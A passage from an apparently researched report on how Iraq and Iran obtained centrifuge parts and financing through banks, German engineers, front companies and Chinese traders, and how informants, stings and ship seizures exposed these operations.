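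Bank employees eventually told the authorities, and the FBI and the Federal Reserve raided the branch in August 1989. Its manager, Christopher Drogoul, pleaded guilty in June 1992 to 60 of the 347 counts against him, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence.

The Senate committee's staff put the unauthorised loans at more than $4 billion, which fits the sum of the farm and industrial lending. Henry Gonzalez, who chaired the House Banking Committee and pursued the case for years, put the total above $5 billion in *Concerns About Foreign Bank Regulation, BNL Loans to Iraq* (1992). Sources disagree more widely over how much the US government had guaranteed. The Senate staff gave $1.6 billion, while exportcontrols.info gives about $900 million.

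The raid interrupted BNL's funding to Iraq for only about five months. BNL stopped honouring many letters of credit, and Iraq threatened to stop paying interest. BNL feared for its profits and the Italian government feared for its other business with Iraq, so in January 1990 the two sides agreed to let Iraq use the roughly $600 million it had not yet spent. Matrix Churchill, in Ohio, was managing the construction of a glass-fibre plant for Iraq. Its main subcontractor had stopped supplying the plant when BNL stopped paying, but shipments sped up after the settlement.

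It is doubtful that the branch deceived everyone. The American judge who sentenced its staff concluded that the bank's head office in Rome knew of the lending, or could have discovered it with minimal diligence. He also put part of the blame on the United States and Italy for encouraging trade with Iraq. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Italian Report Suggests U.S. Knew of Bank's Loans for Iraqi Military* (1992), a draft Italian parliamentary report went further and called it "hardly credible" that the US government had not known, since it had guaranteed nearly $1 billion of the loans. Those guarantees covered food, so they show that American officials knew the branch was lending heavily to Iraq, but not whether anyone knew about the machine tools.

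Iraq defaulted in August 1990. The US government later paid BNL $400 million to settle claims under the farm loan guarantees, according to the Department of Justice's *BNL to Be Paid $400 Million in Agricultural Loan Guarantees* (1995).

### H+H Metalform and the engineers from MAN

Iraq had machine tools and money but lacked a working centrifuge design. It was having trouble with an old, inefficient design from published American research, and improved on it through H+H Metalform, a small German company that made machines for shaping metal into thin-walled tubes.

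H+H's owners, Dietrich Hinze and Peter Huetten, negotiated a DM27 million contract with Nassr in the summer of 1987, but German banks then refused to lend them the money to build the machines. Hinze told Habobi that he would have to turn the order down, and Habobi asked how much he needed. Al-Arabi then paid DM5.5 million and secretly became half-owner of H+H for ten years, according to exportcontrols.info's *H+H Metalform*. H+H later received about DM48 million of Iraqi business. Hinze and Huetten also earned about DM16 million in commissions for bringing in other suppliers, which gave them good reason to act as Iraq's buyers as well as its contractors.

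H+H filed about 20 export applications over three years and gave a civilian use in every one. It described missile parts as components for milk separators or fish-processing equipment. In several cases the German licensing office replied that the goods needed no licence. The office had fewer than 100 employees for about 100,000 applications a year, or about five per employee a working day, and none of them knew anything about missiles. The court that convicted Hinze and Huetten in 1994 treated this as a mitigating circumstance and gave them sentences of less than three years.

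H+H also put Iraq in touch with people who had built modern centrifuges. MAN New Technology in Munich had developed centrifuges as a subcontractor to the German partner in Urenco, whose designs Khan had stolen. Walter Busse, who had retired from MAN, called Hinze early in 1988 about a customer in Brazil. Hinze hired him as a consultant and took him to Baghdad that spring. When the Iraqis asked Busse who else could help, he recommended a former colleague, Bruno Stemmler, who thought MAN had underpaid him for his discoveries.

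Stemmler flew to Baghdad in August 1988 carrying a stack of centrifuge documents 20 to 30 centimetres thick, some with MAN's stamp. Hinze saw them at Frankfurt airport and, according to exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, had his seat moved. The documents included classified early Urenco designs, and Iraq changed its programme to follow them. Stemmler also solved a problem at the Iraqi test site and answered questions for hours. The Iraqis often interviewed him alone because they thought he might be more careful around colleagues.

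The third engineer, Karl Heinz Schaab, had left MAN in 1982, dissatisfied with his position there, he recalled in *Personal Reflections on Cooperation with Iraq in the 1980s* (Schaab 2001). He ran a small firm that made carbon-fibre parts. Iraq's first order, worth about DM500,000, was for armour plating for three cars. The contract was ordinary, but the Iraqis who visited his factory were from the centrifuge programme. Schaab knew this and hoped for more work from them. He later supplied 38 carbon-fibre rotors and several pieces of test equipment, and helped assemble a centrifuge in Baghdad.

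In autumn 1989 Schaab also sold Iraq drawings of an advanced Urenco centrifuge. Stemmler had the drawings but had already given the Iraqis so many documents that he doubted they would pay him well for more. He asked Schaab to act as the seller and wanted 20 per cent for himself. Schaab collected the papers from a locker at a Vienna railway station and asked the Iraqis for DM150,000, and they settled on DM100,000.

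Schaab said that his firm received a total of about DM1 million from Iraq, and its records support this. Papers found in Iraq contain price quotations from the firm for DM2.5 million, but it never supplied about DM1 million of what it quoted, according to exportcontrols.info. Schaab also had an Austrian bank account that received Iraqi money, and reportedly a Swiss one. Less is known about Stemmler's earnings, though he told Schaab that Iraq had paid him for some of his documents. Stemmler died in about 1995, before anyone charged him.

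These were small sums for what Iraq got. A single H+H machine for the centrifuge programme, with its accessories, cost DM6.3 million, more than sixty times the price of the Vienna drawings. Licensing officers had no chance to detect the sale because no one applied for a licence and there was nothing to ship.

Staff at MAN knew by September 1988 that Busse and Stemmler were helping an Arab country with centrifuges, and in January 1989 a supervisor told one of Busse's former employees to stop talking to him. In July 1989 the police detained Stemmler, Busse and Hinze on suspicion of spying for Iraq, questioned them for a day and released them without charges. Hinze thought the police were mainly interested in whether he had filed his export applications properly. All three continued to help Iraq, and the Vienna sale took place after the police had questioned them.

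Schaab received a minor conviction in 1993 for exporting rotors. After Iraq revealed more about his role in 1995, prosecutors reopened the case, and in 1999 he pleaded guilty to treason. The court sentenced him to five years but counted each of his 15 months in a Brazilian jail as three, and he went free. His lawyer, Michael Rietz, thought that few of the Germans had set out to break the law. He said that Iraq never mentioned a bomb, that each step paid well, and that it was hard to back out once involved.

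### What governments knew

Two informants at Matrix Churchill, managing director Henderson and senior employee Mark Gutteridge, gave British intelligence drawings and information about the Iraqi projects. The machinery's general purpose was known even without them. A 1987 British intelligence assessment concluded that Iraq meant to use it "to manufacture its own munitions" after years of paying high prices for Soviet ones.

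The government kept approving most of Matrix Churchill's sales. In October 1988, for example, the company applied to export equipment that it described as for "mechanical engineering" but that was really for making long-range artillery rockets. The licence it received expired in February 1990, before the goods had left. Officials renewed it in July 1990, and only the invasion of Kuwait the following month stopped the shipment.

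Henderson and other Matrix Churchill managers went on trial in 1992 for deceiving the licensing authorities. According to exportcontrols.info, the prosecutors had convincing evidence of the deception. But the defence showed that the government had known the real purpose of the exports and encouraged them, and the case collapsed that November. Parliament demanded an inquiry. Sir Richard Scott, a senior judge, led it and published his report in February 1996.

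Drawing on Scott's report, the institute lists several reasons why officials granted the licences. Refusing them might have exposed the informants and cut off what Britain was learning about Iraq's arms industry. It would also have hurt British manufacturers while other European countries took the orders. And if the machines were making only conventional weapons, they were replacing arms that the Soviet Union would have sold to Iraq anyway. Less excusably, officials did not realise how far Iraq's nuclear programme had got, paid little attention to the military uses of dual-use machines, and ran the licensing system badly.

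Iraq largely used the machines for conventional weapons, as claimed. By the end of 1992 inspectors had found 150 Matrix Churchill machine tools in Iraq. They linked 50 of them to missiles, and few, if any, had served the centrifuge programme before the war. But machines bought to make shells can later make other things, and inspectors judged 13 of the 15 Matrix Churchill machines they assessed at major sites "key" or "useful" for making centrifuge parts.

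The need to protect informants is a better argument, and Lubbers said the CIA made the same one in Khan's case. Still, Britain could act against Habobi's companies when it wanted to. In summer 1989 TDG, which Habobi chaired, and a partner bought a former aircraft factory in Northern Ireland and applied for state aid. The government blocked the aid once it learned who the owners were, because it believed they wanted the factory's technology for Iraqi missiles. That November the government granted Matrix Churchill, which Habobi also chaired, licences to equip an Iraqi munitions plant, on an application that described the machines as civilian. Refusing a subsidy to a new venture was, however, easier than stopping an established manufacturer from selling to its best customer.

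American departments also contradicted each other. In February 1990 the State Department warned nine countries that Nassr was seeking glass-fibre and carbon-fibre technology for possible use in missiles and uranium enrichment. Three months later the Commerce Department was inclined to refuse a licence for the glass-fibre plant that Matrix Churchill's Ohio company was arranging. Matrix Churchill and the Iraqi government objected, and within about two weeks Commerce decided that the export needed no licence. It asked only for a promise that the technology and products would not go to countries such as Libya or the Soviet Union.

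Commerce may not have known about the State Department's warning. The contract was originally with Nassr, but Iraq had since changed the buyer to another organisation, which was secretly part of the missile programme and wrote to Commerce from a post office box at a ministry. There may also have been a technical reason, since the plant's product was probably of a lower grade than the material in the warning. In January 1993 Gonzalez was still asking in the Congressional Record whether Britain had ever told Washington what it knew about Matrix Churchill and the bank.

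### The centrifuge programme in January 1991

When the bombing began in January 1991, Iraq had tested single centrifuges but had not produced any significant amount of enriched uranium with them, according to exportcontrols.info. A plant that enriched enough uranium for even one bomb a year would have needed thousands of centrifuges.

In an early test in April 1990, Schaab helped the Iraqis put a rotor into a test stand they had built themselves. The rotor reached only half the intended speed, and they damaged it by switching the machine off too abruptly. Tests continued for months, and the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons programmes after the 2003 invasion, credited the pre-1991 programme with successfully testing one centrifuge design. Inspectors believed that by early 1991 the team was close to being able to build and run a centrifuge with confidence.

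Iraq's purchases were far ahead of its engineering. In 1989 a middleman obtained 100 tonnes of high-strength steel for Iraq from an Austrian mill, which needed no export licence because of a gap in Austrian law. The mill apparently thought the customer was Pakistan. Between January and May 1990 a group of German suppliers shipped parts for centrifuge motors, enough for 10,000 machines by one expert witness's count, according to an account of the court case on acamedia.info. These orders alone would have made the programme look much closer to a bomb than it was. Iraq was still building a factory at Al Furat to make complete centrifuges in quantity. The contract called for completion in December 1990, but the work was late, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Background on Al Furat as Envisioned by Iraq in the 1980s*.

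The institute thinks that if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it would probably have had centrifuge plants by the mid-1990s that could supply several weapons a year. This assumes that its foreign help would have continued. Schaab said that Iraq had well-educated scientists but lacked technicians who could turn a drawing into a finished part, and that he had often filled this gap himself. He had an interest in making the Iraqis sound less capable, but their trouble with equipment they already owned supports his account. Iraq was also building electromagnetic enrichment plants, which gave it another route to a bomb.

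Iraq acknowledged that export controls by groups of supplier countries had significantly affected its chemical, biological and missile programmes in the late 1980s, according to the United Nations (2005). Inspectors from UNMOVIC, the UN body that later monitored Iraq's weapons, added that Iraq got around many restrictions with brokers and false end-user certificates. By contrast, Iraq's centrifuge buyers faced only the controls that individual countries had adopted on their own before the 1992 dual-use list.

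The UN embargo of August 1990 applied everywhere at once, and it did more damage. Iraq had ordered a machine from a Swiss company to make carbon-fibre rotors domestically. After the embargo, the company could not collect its payment without delivering, so it agreed to send the machine to a front company in Singapore. The machine then got only as far as Jordan, where inspectors found it in an Amman warehouse in 1995.

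## How Iran bought centrifuge parts

Iran started its centrifuge programme in 1985 and bought foreign equipment for it for decades, changing its methods as governments learned to recognise them. It bought designs and machines from Khan, placed orders with Western manufacturers in a university's name, and later relied on traders in China and the Gulf. Unlike Libya, which had ordered a finished plant, Iran mostly bought what it needed to build its own.

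### Khan's designs and used centrifuges

Iran's first deal with Khan came in 1987, but they may have been talking earlier. The Malaysian police reported an allegation that Heinz Mebus, a German engineer who had since died, took part in talks between Khan and Iran about centrifuge designs in 1984 or 1985.

Iran bought used centrifuges in the mid-1990s for about $6,000 each, if the $3 million in cash covered all 500 machines that Albright and Hinderstein count. These were too few to enrich much uranium, but Iranian engineers could take them apart and copy them. Albright and Hinderstein think it unlikely that Iran could have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without the network's help.

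Iran also needed vacuum equipment, measuring instruments and technical information to build enough centrifuges for a plant, and it was already looking for these in Europe and the United States.

### Orders in a university's name

Many of these orders came from the Physics Research Center, a military-linked institute founded in Tehran in 1989. The evidence is about 1,600 telexes, typed messages that companies sent over teleprinters before email. Western and Israeli intelligence agencies were following the messages in the early 1990s, according to Global Issues' *Misread Telexes Led Analysts to See Iran Nuclear Arms Programme* (2014). The public first saw many of them in 2012, when Albright's institute published a series of studies.

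The Physics Research Centre often bought through Sharif University of Technology. According to *The Physics Research Center Telexes*, by Albright and Brannan, the university's purchasing department placed the orders, but the centre and its head, Sayyed Abbas Shahmoradi-Zavareh, appeared in the messages about payment. In one case, a European supplier could not collect its money from the Frankfurt branch of an Iranian bank. The branch sent its questions to the centre's telex number, although the university was officially the buyer.

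The same supplier had a letter from 1991 in which the university's head, Ali Akbar Salehi, promised that students would use the goods for teaching and research. Salehi later became Iran's foreign minister. Albright and Brannan conclude that he knew about the centre's purchases and probably about the deception. Israel Hayom reported that Iran's mission to the United Nations denied he had ever done anything illicit.

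Some suppliers did refuse. The university once asked this European company for prices on items, and said or at least implied that they were for "nuclear research and uranium enrichment". The company replied that it could not quote for fear of breaking export laws. The United States also refused to let the university have an instrument for analysing radiation.

Most orders revealed less, and a supplier who saw only one of them had little evidence of its purpose. A physics department may well need a vacuum pump. It may even need a whole body counter, which measures the radioactivity in a person and which the university also ordered. But the telexes as a whole included requests for goods for centrifuges, for converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use, and for producing heavy water, which some reactors need, as well as requests for computer codes useful in designing weapons. A university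 department would be unlikely to want all of these.

The centre had its own way of numbering messages, and part of each reference number indicated which department wanted the goods. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Telexes* traces two inquiries from the university's telex machine to the centre's Department 6, which bought radiation-safety equipment. Albright and Brannan trace another order to Department 2, which they associate with centrifuges, although the messages about that order never mentioned the centre. To the supplier, the number would have looked like any other customer's reference, because only someone with many of the messages could work out what it meant.

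Global Issues argues that analysts read too much into the telexes. It points out that the goods all had other uses, and that the agencies were alarmed because the telex number belonged to an institute known to have military contracts. ZNetwork's *Misreading Iran's Intentions* adds that in 2007 and 2008 Iran produced evidence that university teachers and researchers had wanted the equipment, after which the IAEA treated the question as settled for the time being. According to Ynetnews, Iran has acknowledged that the centre was connected to the military but says that its nuclear work concerned radiation detection and preparing for attacks.

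Iran's explanation fits the whole body counters quite well but is much less convincing for the centrifuge and uranium conversion equipment. In 2008 the IAEA still listed the centre as an institute whose role it needed to understand better, according to Iran Watch's *Physics Research Center (PHRC)*. The telexes are good evidence that a military-linked body was buying enrichment equipment under a university's name, but weaker evidence that Iran had decided to build a bomb, because the same equipment can make reactor fuel.

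Governments acted on what they had seen. In December 1993 the journalist Mark Hibbs quoted a senior German export official as saying that any transfer to Sharif University would be "categorically blocked", according to Arms Control Wonk (2014). The centre used the university's name less after press reports that year. It could also use other names, including a second university and Kala Naft, an oil and gas purchasing company that Britain and Japan did not sanction until about ten years later. Blocking Sharif University deprived Iran of a good cover, but it also meant that licensing officers could rely less on the university's name to spot the centre's orders.

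### Traders in China and the Gulf

By the 2000s Iran was buying much of its equipment through private traders abroad. Gaps in many countries' export controls helped these traders. *Illicit Trade Networks* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 120 of the 200 countries and territories it assessed had no general export controls. China, where several of Iran's most important suppliers worked, had controls and belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but membership did not guarantee strict enforcement.

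One way Iran avoided export licences was to buy goods that did not need them. US prosecutors alleged that, from 2005, the Chinese trader Sihai Cheng sold thousands of Chinese-made valves, switches and other parts to Seyed Abolfazl Shahab Jamili, who ran a trading company in Tehran. Iran also tried to make some controlled instruments itself, from imported components that were less sensitive than the finished product. A control list can name an instrument fairly easily, but it is harder to list every component without interfering with much ordinary trade.

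Dubai remained useful as a false destination. In 2012 US officials stopped a 25-ton lathe, worth $800,000, that a Pennsylvania manufacturer was sending to Iran with papers that listed Dubai as the destination. The company and its chief executive pleaded guilty, according to Iran Times (2014). Another network, active from about 2011 to 2017, used firms in China, Portugal and Turkey. One of its organisers proposed paying for goods with money owed to Iran for oil, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Illicit Procurement Network Used Firms in China, Portugal, and Turkey*. Such a payment would not have had to leave Iran, so a bank watching for transfers from Tehran would have missed it.

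The size of an order could still expose a buyer. In February 2013 the Institute for Science and International Security reported that an Iranian company had asked a Chinese supplier for 100,000 ring magnets, which help hold a spinning centrifuge upright. Iran's older centrifuge model used two magnets each, so the order was enough for 50,000 machines. It was unclear whether Iran received any magnets, but the inquiry suggested plans for a far larger programme than the one inspectors could see.

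Iran's more advanced centrifuges needed a high-strength grade of carbon fibre that few countries make. Iran sought it abroad and tried to produce its own. By July 2015, researchers at King's College London (2015) had published studies of two Iranian carbon-fibre plants. A state that can make a material at home no longer has to reveal its needs by ordering it from abroad, although it may still have to import the machinery.

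### The MKS pressure transducers

Pressure transducers measure the pressure of a gas. Centrifuge plants use large numbers of them to monitor the vacuum, and only a few companies make suitable ones. One of the best is MKS Instruments, of Andover, Massachusetts. Exporting its transducers from the United States to China requires a licence, and exporting them to Iran is illegal.

In February 2009 Eyvaz Technic, a Tehran company that supplied the centrifuge programme, asked Jamili for 790 transducers, saying it could no longer buy them directly in England. Jamili passed the request to Cheng, who approached MKS's sales office in Shanghai and claimed to have a customer in Singapore. The staff asked who the customer was and refused to deal with Cheng when he would not say.

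Cheng then got the name of the office's local agent through a friend. The agent was also worried about the end user and told Cheng that the goods must not go to the Middle East, because he would lose his business with MKS if anyone found out. Cheng won him over with the size of the order and wrote to Jamili that they had been lucky to meet a man "who loves money too much".

Luck had less to do with it than Cheng thought, because the agent was part of a scheme in which employees of MKS Shanghai had been diverting transducers since 2007. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Charged with Illegal Export of Sensitive Technology to China* (2012) describes how Qiang Hu, the office's sales manager, and his colleagues got the goods out of the United States. They ordered extra transducers on licences that belonged to genuine Chinese customers, and they obtained new licences for a front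 company. They told headquarters that this company made medical cleaning equipment.

Headquarters applied for the licences in good faith. When its auditors visited Shanghai, the staff hid the accurate books and showed them a false set in which every transducer had gone to an authorised customer. An auditor could probably have uncovered the scheme by asking a few of those customers how many transducers they had received, because the customers had never ordered the extra ones. A post-shipment check on the front company might also have worked, because an inspector could have asked to see the cleaning equipment.

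The first four deliveries, between April and August 2009, contained 185 transducers. Another 1,000 followed between about May 2010 and early 2011. The Iranians had asked for small lots because they feared a big order would attract the attention of MKS or the US government, but the last two lots contained 200 and 300. Cheng received more than $1.8 million for all 1,185 transducers.

Cheng removed the serial numbers so that nobody could trace the goods back to Shanghai. In April 2011 the centrifuge programme's buyers asked whether instruments without labels or serial numbers had really come from the American factory, and Cheng had to reassure them. He had been sending Jamili photographs of the transducers in their original cartons, and these photographs later became evidence against him.

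Albright and colleagues estimate that the centrifuges Iran had installed by early 2012 needed about 1,160 transducers, and that those installed a year later needed about 1,780. Cheng may therefore have supplied most of what the two enrichment plants used in those years. The estimate relies on a photograph and old Pakistani drawings, and Albright was an expert witness for the prosecution, which wanted to show that the sales had mattered. But evidence from Iran's own buyers partly supports the estimate. In June 2011 Jamili told Cheng that they had enough in stock for the next six months and did not want another thousand.

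### How investigators caught Hu and Cheng

Police arrested Hu in May 2012 at a hotel near MKS headquarters while he was on a business trip. The arrest was reportedly the result of a sting operation (Stewart 2014, *Enforcement action continues in relation to Iran's procurement of pressure transducers*). Albright and colleagues found few earlier signs that export officials could have noticed. The main one was an unusual rise in shipments to the Shanghai office, but this could also have meant that the office was selling well.

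In 2008 the Iranian president's website published photographs of Mahmoud Ahmadinejad touring the enrichment site at Natanz, and MKS transducers were visible among the centrifuges. Cheng did not sell his first transducers until the following year, so Iran must already have had another source, perhaps the one in England or an earlier customer of Hu's group.

Hu pleaded guilty in October 2013 and received a 34-month sentence. He admitted to using licences fraudulently, but Stewart notes that he may not have known that any of the goods were for Iran. Cheng certainly knew, since he had looked up Kalaye Electric, the company building Iran's centrifuge plants, and found a web page that linked it to weapons of mass destruction.

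British police arrested Cheng in February 2014, when he came to watch a football match. The FBI recovered his correspondence with Jamili from his computer, including more than 60,000 lines of chat going back to 2006. He pleaded guilty in December 2015, and in January 2016 a judge in Boston sentenced him to nine years. She found that he had "knowingly provided material support to develop a nuclear weapon", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods*. ICE's *Chinese national sentenced to 9 years for providing US goods* called this the longest sentence an American court had ever given for export violations.

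Jamili never stood trial because the United States dropped the charges that same month in a prisoner exchange with Iran. The 2015 nuclear deal, which included an official channel for nuclear purchases, took effect the same day. The Diplomat's *The Chinese Smuggler and the Iran Deal* (2016) suggested that dropping the charges might weaken the case's deterrent effect on Chinese companies.

The arrests came too late to keep any of these transducers from Iran. The last known delivery was in early 2011, more than a year before Hu's arrest and three years before Cheng's. Even after the arrests, investigators could account for only part of what Hu's group had sold. Hu admitted to diverting more than $6.5 million worth of transducers, according to Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran*. Cheng's sales come to less than a third of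 this, and the public record does not identify most of the other buyers. Albright and colleagues speculate that these buyers included the centrifuge programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

### What the controls achieved

The controls made the transducers more expensive, but not by enough to matter to a government. Cheng's first price was $1,850 each, while legitimate customers paid about $1,000 to $1,200. Even if Iran overpaid by $800 on every one, it spent less than $1 million extra in total.

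They also slowed the purchase down. Iran asked for 790 transducers in February 2009, had received only 185 by the end of that summer, and received no more for nine months. Haggling over prices caused part of the delay, as did competition among Iranian traders, who undercut and betrayed one another. Sanctions added to it by making it hard to move money out of the country. By mid-2011, however, the programme had more transducers than it needed, so a shortage of them did not limit the number of centrifuges it could run.

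Buying through smugglers also made it hard for Iran to know what it was getting. A buyer with a false name and no serial number cannot ask the manufacturer whether a part is genuine or complain if it fails, and cannot easily rule out tampering. King's College London's *Sabotage?* (2014) reports that in September 2014 Iran's atomic energy organisation exhibited foreign equipment that it said had been sabotaged before delivery. It had held a similar exhibition in 2012. Iran had reasons to exaggerate, since sabotage is a less embarrassing explanation for breakdowns than bad engineering. But even a few real cases would have forced its engineers to inspect everything they bought. The best-known attack on the programme, the Stuxnet computer virus, damaged centrifuges at Natanz in 2010 through the software that controlled them.

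Stewart writes that, despite national and international controls, Iran obtained enough American transducers to run both Natanz and Fordow. By early 2013 Iran had installed 89 groups of its first centrifuge model at the two sites, or roughly 15,000 machines.

Khan claimed to be producing weapon-grade uranium about seven years after he returned to Pakistan, whereas Iran started in 1985 and was still building its main plant in 2002. Export controls were much tighter by then than in the 1970s, which probably explains some of the difference. But Iran was also at war until 1988 and had no one with Khan's experience of the European industry, so nobody can say with much confidence how many of the extra years were due to the controls. The controls probably mattered most in the 1990s, when Iran could not yet make centrifuges reliably and a refused order might hold up work on the whole design. Once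 Iran had a working design and several traders competing to supply it, it could usually buy from another supplier when an order was refused.

Albright and colleagues value such delays because they give diplomacy more time. But in an earlier article, *Detecting and Disrupting Illicit Nuclear Trade after A.Q. Khan*, Albright, Brannan and Stricker complained that the big successes against secret nuclear programmes had too often depended on interdictions, intelligence operations and military attacks, after the ordinary controls had failed.

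### Iranian buying since the 2025 war

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged facilities that probably held a lot of sensitive equipment, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12 Day War*. If Iran decides to rebuild, it will have to replace much of this equipment and get some of the replacements from abroad.

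UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal returned in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of breaking the deal. The sanctions again require every country to keep listed nuclear goods from Iran. China and Russia say the sanctions were not lawfully restored, so they may have the least effect in China, where Iran's buyers have found some of their most useful middlemen.

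US prosecutors were still bringing cases against such middlemen shortly before the war. In 2023 they charged four Chinese nationals with using front companies to send American dual-use goods to Iranian military organisations, according to *Case Study on smuggling sensitive U.S.-origin items through Chinese front companies* (Cheng, 2024). A separate indictment that year accused an employee of a Chinese company of supplying materials for Iran's missiles. These are allegations, and the four defendants in the first case were still at large in August 2024. Hu's scheme ran for about five years before anyone was arrested, and Cheng's messages became public some years after he wrote them. The details of any Iranian purchases of centrifuge parts in 2026 may therefore not come out until the end of the decade.

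## How the three buying operations were uncovered

The breakthroughs in uncovering these operations came from paid informants, a manufacturer who was suspicious of an order, the search of a ship, inspectors with unusual legal powers and a group of exiles. Licensing offices did little. Each breakthrough revealed part of an operation, but other parts usually kept running.

### The trigger components at Heathrow

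In September 1988 Ali Daghir, who ran a company called Euromac near London, asked CSI Technologies, a California manufacturer, for custom-made capacitors. A capacitor stores electrical energy and can release it very fast. They have many industrial uses, but US officials later said the specifications left no doubt that these were for setting off nuclear weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Accuses Iraq in A-Trigger Plot* (1990), the order made CSI's president, Jerold Kowalsky, suspicious, and he alerted the US Customs Service.

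Kowalsky kept negotiating, now with help from an undercover customs agent. By May 1989, US officials said, Euromac's staff had told the two men that the capacitors were for Al Qaqaa, an Iraqi state establishment that worked on missiles and explosives. Customs also learned that Euromac, which posed as a food exporter, was an Iraqi purchasing office that had bought millions of dollars' worth of military goods during the war with Iran. A licensing officer could hardly have learned this from an application form, but a manufacturer can reasonably ask what a custom-made part is for, and a buyer who wants the part has to give some answer.

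Euromac paid $10,000 for 100 capacitors, and CSI sent 40 of them to Heathrow in March 1990. British officials replaced them with dummies and waited until the crate, labelled as air-conditioning units, was about to go onto an Iraqi Airways flight to Baghdad. The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, congratulated the customs service in Parliament the next day, according to Hansard (1990).

A British jury convicted Daghir and an employee in June 1991, but the Court of Appeal quashed both convictions three years later. The Independent's *Law Report* (1994) explains that the law covered any electronic equipment specially designed for military use, but the prosecution chose to argue that these capacitors were designed for a nuclear bomb. The defence produced evidence that they were not, even if they had some other military use. The judge then let the jury convict on any military use, so jurors could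 have treated the defence's own evidence as proof of guilt.

No court settled what the capacitors were for. Iraq said in a statement published by the IAEA that they were for a laser system. Defence lawyers argued that UN inspections in Iraq had found no sign of such devices in the nuclear programme, according to The Independent. US Customs said the buyers had also asked about krytrons, a type of fast electrical switch, but a British minister told Parliament that he knew of no Iraqi attempt to get them in the United States (Hansard, April 1990).

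The sting revealed much about one purchasing office but very little about how Iraq meant to obtain uranium for a bomb. The day after the seizure, a State Department spokesman said the United States did not foresee an Iraqi nuclear weapon in the near term. A few weeks later, Schaab was in Baghdad, helping install a centrifuge rotor in its test stand.

CSI had dismissed Kowalsky by June 1991. He believed the board fired him because it feared the publicity would lead to terrorist attacks, but the company denied that his part in the sting had anything to do with it, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). Either way, his case can't have encouraged other manufacturers to report their customers.

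### The Tinners and the CIA

European intelligence services knew who many of Khan's suppliers were and watched them for years. *Shopping for Bombs* (Corera, 2006) says the services monitored their phones and order books, and one supplier told Corera he knew all his deals with Khan were watched. But the services were looking for sales to Pakistan. Corera thinks they should have noticed that the same men had started to supply other countries.

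Someone who followed only Khan, or only shipments to Pakistan, would have missed the first sale to Iran, in 1987. Khan did not attend the meeting in a Dubai hotel room where his representatives and several European businessmen made the deal, and he received less than a quarter of the money.

By Corera's account, Western agencies lost track of Khan in the 1990s, just as his sales were growing. In the late 1990s the CIA and Britain's MI6 began to target the businessmen around him, and by about 2000 they had a reasonably good idea that he had made a deal with Libya. According to Arms Control Wonk (2008), George Tenet, then the CIA director, also dated the agency's access to the late 1990s and credited "a series of daring operations over several years".

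The best-known informants were the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers. Friedrich Tinner had worked with Khan since the 1970s. His son Urs was the consultant who set up the machine tools at SCOPE in Malaysia, and his other son, Marco, handled the family firm's accounts. An earlier warning about Friedrich had come in 1990, when Jordan impounded goods he had sent to Iraq's centrifuge programme in breach of the UN embargo. He went on supplying Khan for more than a decade.

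It is unclear when the Tinners started working for the CIA. The journalist Douglas Frantz, citing intelligence sources, said the agency recruited Urs as early as 2000 (*Swiss nuclear smuggling suspect claims CIA link*, Indiana Daily Student, 2009). The *New York Times* also gave 2000 and said that Urs later brought in his father and brother (*Swiss family used to thwart N-supplies, says NYT*, Dawn).

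Friedrich gave a Swiss court a different account in September 2012. He said that he had made the first contact himself and then involved his sons, and that they had signed a $1 million contract with a CIA front company. The contract was dated 18 June 2003. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*, report that Urs did not contradict him. According to Swissinfo, a Swiss parliamentary report says instead that six CIA agents won Marco’s cooperation on 21 June 2003, three days after the date on the contract, when they came to him with what they called a search warrant.

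If Urs was an informant from 2000, the CIA had a source inside SCOPE throughout the Libyan order and let several shipments leave before it stopped one. If the family joined in June 2003, the agency had their help for less than four months before the seizure and must have learned about Libya from someone else.

Friedrich's date deserves some weight because he might have gained by claiming more work for the CIA, which the prosecutors were willing to treat as a reason for leniency if proven. But the work was also an offence under Swiss law, and he refused to discuss parts of it. The Swiss government, under American pressure, had also destroyed about 900,000 files of evidence, so the question may never be settled.

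The judges asked repeatedly for proof that the family's service had helped to break up the network, but the Tinners would not give any. The court concluded that they had acted mainly out of fear and for money. It heard that the family had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, 22.5 million of it from Tahir. The Tinners admitted that they had known by 1998 or 1999 that they were helping Libya towards nuclear weapons, and they had not told the authorities. The court still accepted a plea bargain that sent none of them back to prison.

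Urs has claimed a larger role, saying in a television documentary that he tipped off American intelligence about the Libyan shipment, according to Dawn. The writer Ron Suskind's account fits this claim. He says the CIA timed the seizure to coincide with Urs's departure from Malaysia with his hard disk and personnel file (Arms Control Wonk (2006)). The Malaysian police thought Urs had taken them to leave no trace of himself, which may also be true.

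Corera reports that the agencies, despite good sources, never identified another customer they had overheard Khan's associates discussing. They also disagreed about how to use what they knew. American and British officials considered blowing up some of the plants in Malaysia but ruled it out. They worried that other governments would not trust their intelligence, and after September 2001 Washington needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda.

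### The seizure of the *BBC China*

In the early autumn of 2003 American and British agents learned that a German-owned ship would leave a Persian Gulf state with centrifuge parts for Libya. They told the German authorities, who contacted the owner, and a US Navy ship escorted the *BBC China* to Taranto in Italy. This account comes from DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004). On 4 October officials took off five containers. The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004) lists the SCOPE parts inside:

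| Part | Number seized |
|---|---|
| Casing | 2,208 |
| Molecular pump | 2,208 |
| Crash ring | 2,208 |
| Top end | 1,680 |
| Top spacer | 608 |
| Positioner | 10,549 |
| Stationary tube | 1,056 |
| Clamp holder | 400 |
| Flange | 4,525 |
| **Total** | **25,442** |

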